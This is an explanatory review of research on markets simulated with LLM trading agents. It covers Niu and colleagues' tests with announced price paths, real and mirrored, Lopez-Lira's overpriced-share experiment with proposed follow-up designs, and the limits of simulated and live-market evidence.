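Niu and colleagues divide a market's failures into two stages. The agents may fail to turn information into suitable decisions, or they may decide well but the market can't turn their decisions into the right price. In *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to tell these failures apart using only the information that enters the market and the prices that come out.

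A November 2026 study simulated five Chinese sector indices over 51 trading days in the summer of 2023. Each index had its own market with ten agents running on DeepSeek-Chat. Every morning the program gave all ten agents a reference level, without telling them to follow it. In one version, the level was the real index's close that day. In the other, it was the mirror image of that close, so if the real index had risen from 1,000 to 1,050, the program announced 950.

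The score measures how closely the simulated price followed the announced path. It gives equal weight to the price's distance from the path and to whether the two were high and low on the same days. A perfect match scores 1. For an index that typically moves 1% a day, a price that is off by 1% on average and has a rank correlation of 0.9 with the path scores about 0.91.

Without news, the announcements raised the score from 0.61 to 0.92 for the real path and from 0.47 to 0.88 for the mirrored one. A price that never moved would also have scored 0.61 against the real path, so without the announcements the market had not been tracking that path in any useful way.

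The mix of agents also mattered. The score, averaged over both paths, was 0.89 with zero or three technical traders, 0.81 with five, and 0.36 with ten. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that a market's structure determines whether it can reach a given price. But technical traders are supposed to follow past prices, so they may simply have ignored the announcement. That would be a failure of the first stage, and prices alone can't rule it out. Checking the simulator's order records to see whether the technical traders bid near the announced level would help settle the question.

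The experiment with starting portfolios gives clearer evidence of a structural cause. It suggests that a market can favour one direction because of what its traders own, even when their instructions stay the same. Agents couldn't borrow or sell short, so those with little cash couldn't buy much and those with few shares couldn't sell much. The typical gap between the scores for the real and mirrored paths was smallest, at 0.04, when agents started with 70% of their wealth in shares. It was 0.23 when they started with 30% and 0.18 when they started with 90%.

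To test whether agents used outside information, the researchers added company data and then news. This information should help the price follow the real path more than the mirrored one. The score for the real path was higher than the score for the mirrored path by 0.034 with company data, and by 0.049 with both company data and news. Adding news also lowered both scores, probably because it competed with the announcements, so anyone who looked at only one score might conclude that news had made the market worse.

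The rise in the lead is small, and Niu and colleagues have not yet measured how much their results vary between seeds. DeepSeek-Chat was also released after the summer it simulated, so it may have been trained on some of what happened. The announcements are the most convincing part of the study because they show that these agents will move a price towards a public number even when that number is the reverse of the truth.

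### The share that stayed near $56

In Lopez-Lira's market, $28 is a sound benchmark for the $56 share because there was no buy-back. The valuations are the first step to fail, since many agents thought the share was worth far more than $28.

The program records every agent's valuation, order and reasons, so a researcher could learn a lot without running the simulation again. If only the two optimists gave high valuations in the first round, their instructions were probably responsible. If the default investors and speculators did too, the opening price probably influenced them. A probe with opening prices of $14, $28 and $56 would test this.

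The records would also show how much trading the price was based on. The program updates the price only when shares trade, so if every agent bid less than $28 and asked for more than $28, nothing would trade and the reported price would stay at $56. Lopez-Lira's matching rule can also preserve an old price, because it first matches market orders with each other at the current price. If optimists place market orders to buy 3,000 shares and speculators place market orders to sell 3,000, all 3,000 trade at $56, even if the best posted bid is far lower.

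The next step is to repeat the original market about 40 times, because the price in another run opened at $56 and fell to $28 in one round. If the share usually stays overpriced, the following changes would distinguish between the possible causes.

| Change to the market | What a fall towards $28 would suggest |
|---|---|
| Tell every agent that the share is worth $28 | Wrong valuations kept the price high |
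| Replace the optimists with default investors | The optimists' demand kept it high |
| Allow sellers to use only market orders | Sellers had been waiting for a better price |
| Send market orders straight to the order book | Matching at the old price had preserved it |
| Allow short selling | Agents who wanted to sell had too few shares |
| Announce a buy-back at $28 after round 15 | Agents had hoped to resell at a high price |
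| Continue for 60 rounds | The correction was only slow |

A researcher who tells agents the true value should also try announcing a false value of $40, because Niu and colleagues' agents followed a false number. If the price settles at $40, the agents are following the announcement instead of working out the value from the dividend.

Wrong valuations and the optimists are the main suspected causes, so it makes sense to test them together in four versions of the market: the original, one with only the valuations corrected, one with only the optimism removed, and one with both changes. If each change alone brings the price down, the overpricing needed both causes. If the price falls only with both changes, either cause was enough to sustain it. With 40 runs of each version, eight agents and 15 rounds, this would take 19,200 decisions. Repeating the four versions from $14 would show whether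 the same causes explain why that market behaved differently.

### Why testing agents can't replace running the market

A probe shows how an agent responds to a situation, but the market determines which situations arise. Suppose six agents in a forecasting market each choose between two forecasts every round. The group's average can then take seven values, so ten rounds allow about 280 million different price histories, too many to test an agent on each one. Running the market shows which histories its agents produce.

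Testing agents at a range of prices matters most when they adapt. GPT-5 Mini forecast about 60 in a market of its own copies but followed the trend among Qwen3-14B agents. A researcher who had tested it only at prices near 60 would have had no reason to expect it to follow the trend.

Probes can still supply most of the evidence when decisions depend on only a few things. Most of the simulations in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* relied on answers recorded from single agents, but finding how many agents it takes to cause a crash also required a price rule and many agents selling at once.

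### What a simulated market can't show

Researchers often judge a simulated market by whether it reproduces known features of real prices. In real markets, turbulent days tend to cluster, and extreme price changes are more common than a bell curve predicts. Ren and colleagues report that TwinMarket, the simulator Niu and colleagues used, reproduced both patterns with up to 1,000 LLM investors. But LiCalzi and Pellizzari's simple rule-following traders also produced occasional extreme changes. If very different traders can create the same pattern, we can't tell from the pattern which of them are realistic. Niu and colleagues add that matching one historical price path can't establish how a market would respond to different information.

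The results also become outdated when models change, as the two versions of Llama in Ouyang and Sui's experiment show. Ren and colleagues point out that providers can update a model they host, so the same model name may not always refer to the same trader. Researchers can at least record the exact version and keep their tests so that others can repeat them on newer models.

There is little evidence from live markets of how LLM agents affect prices. *LiveTradeBench* and *When Agents Trade* (2025) examine how agents behave and whether they make money, but don't establish how the agents affect prices. A small agent in a large market barely moves the price, so a live trial measures this effect little better than a replay of past market data. Simulations also leave out ordinary features of trading. *CLQT* cites an audit of 19 studies that let LLM agents trade over time, only one of which reported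 an explicit model of trading costs.

Ren and colleagues found few studies of agents trading together in a live market. None of the studies they reviewed had applied existing measures of herding, such as the correlation between agents' positions, to live trading by agents. Doing so would require records from many firms that identify which orders came from LLM agents and which models those agents used.
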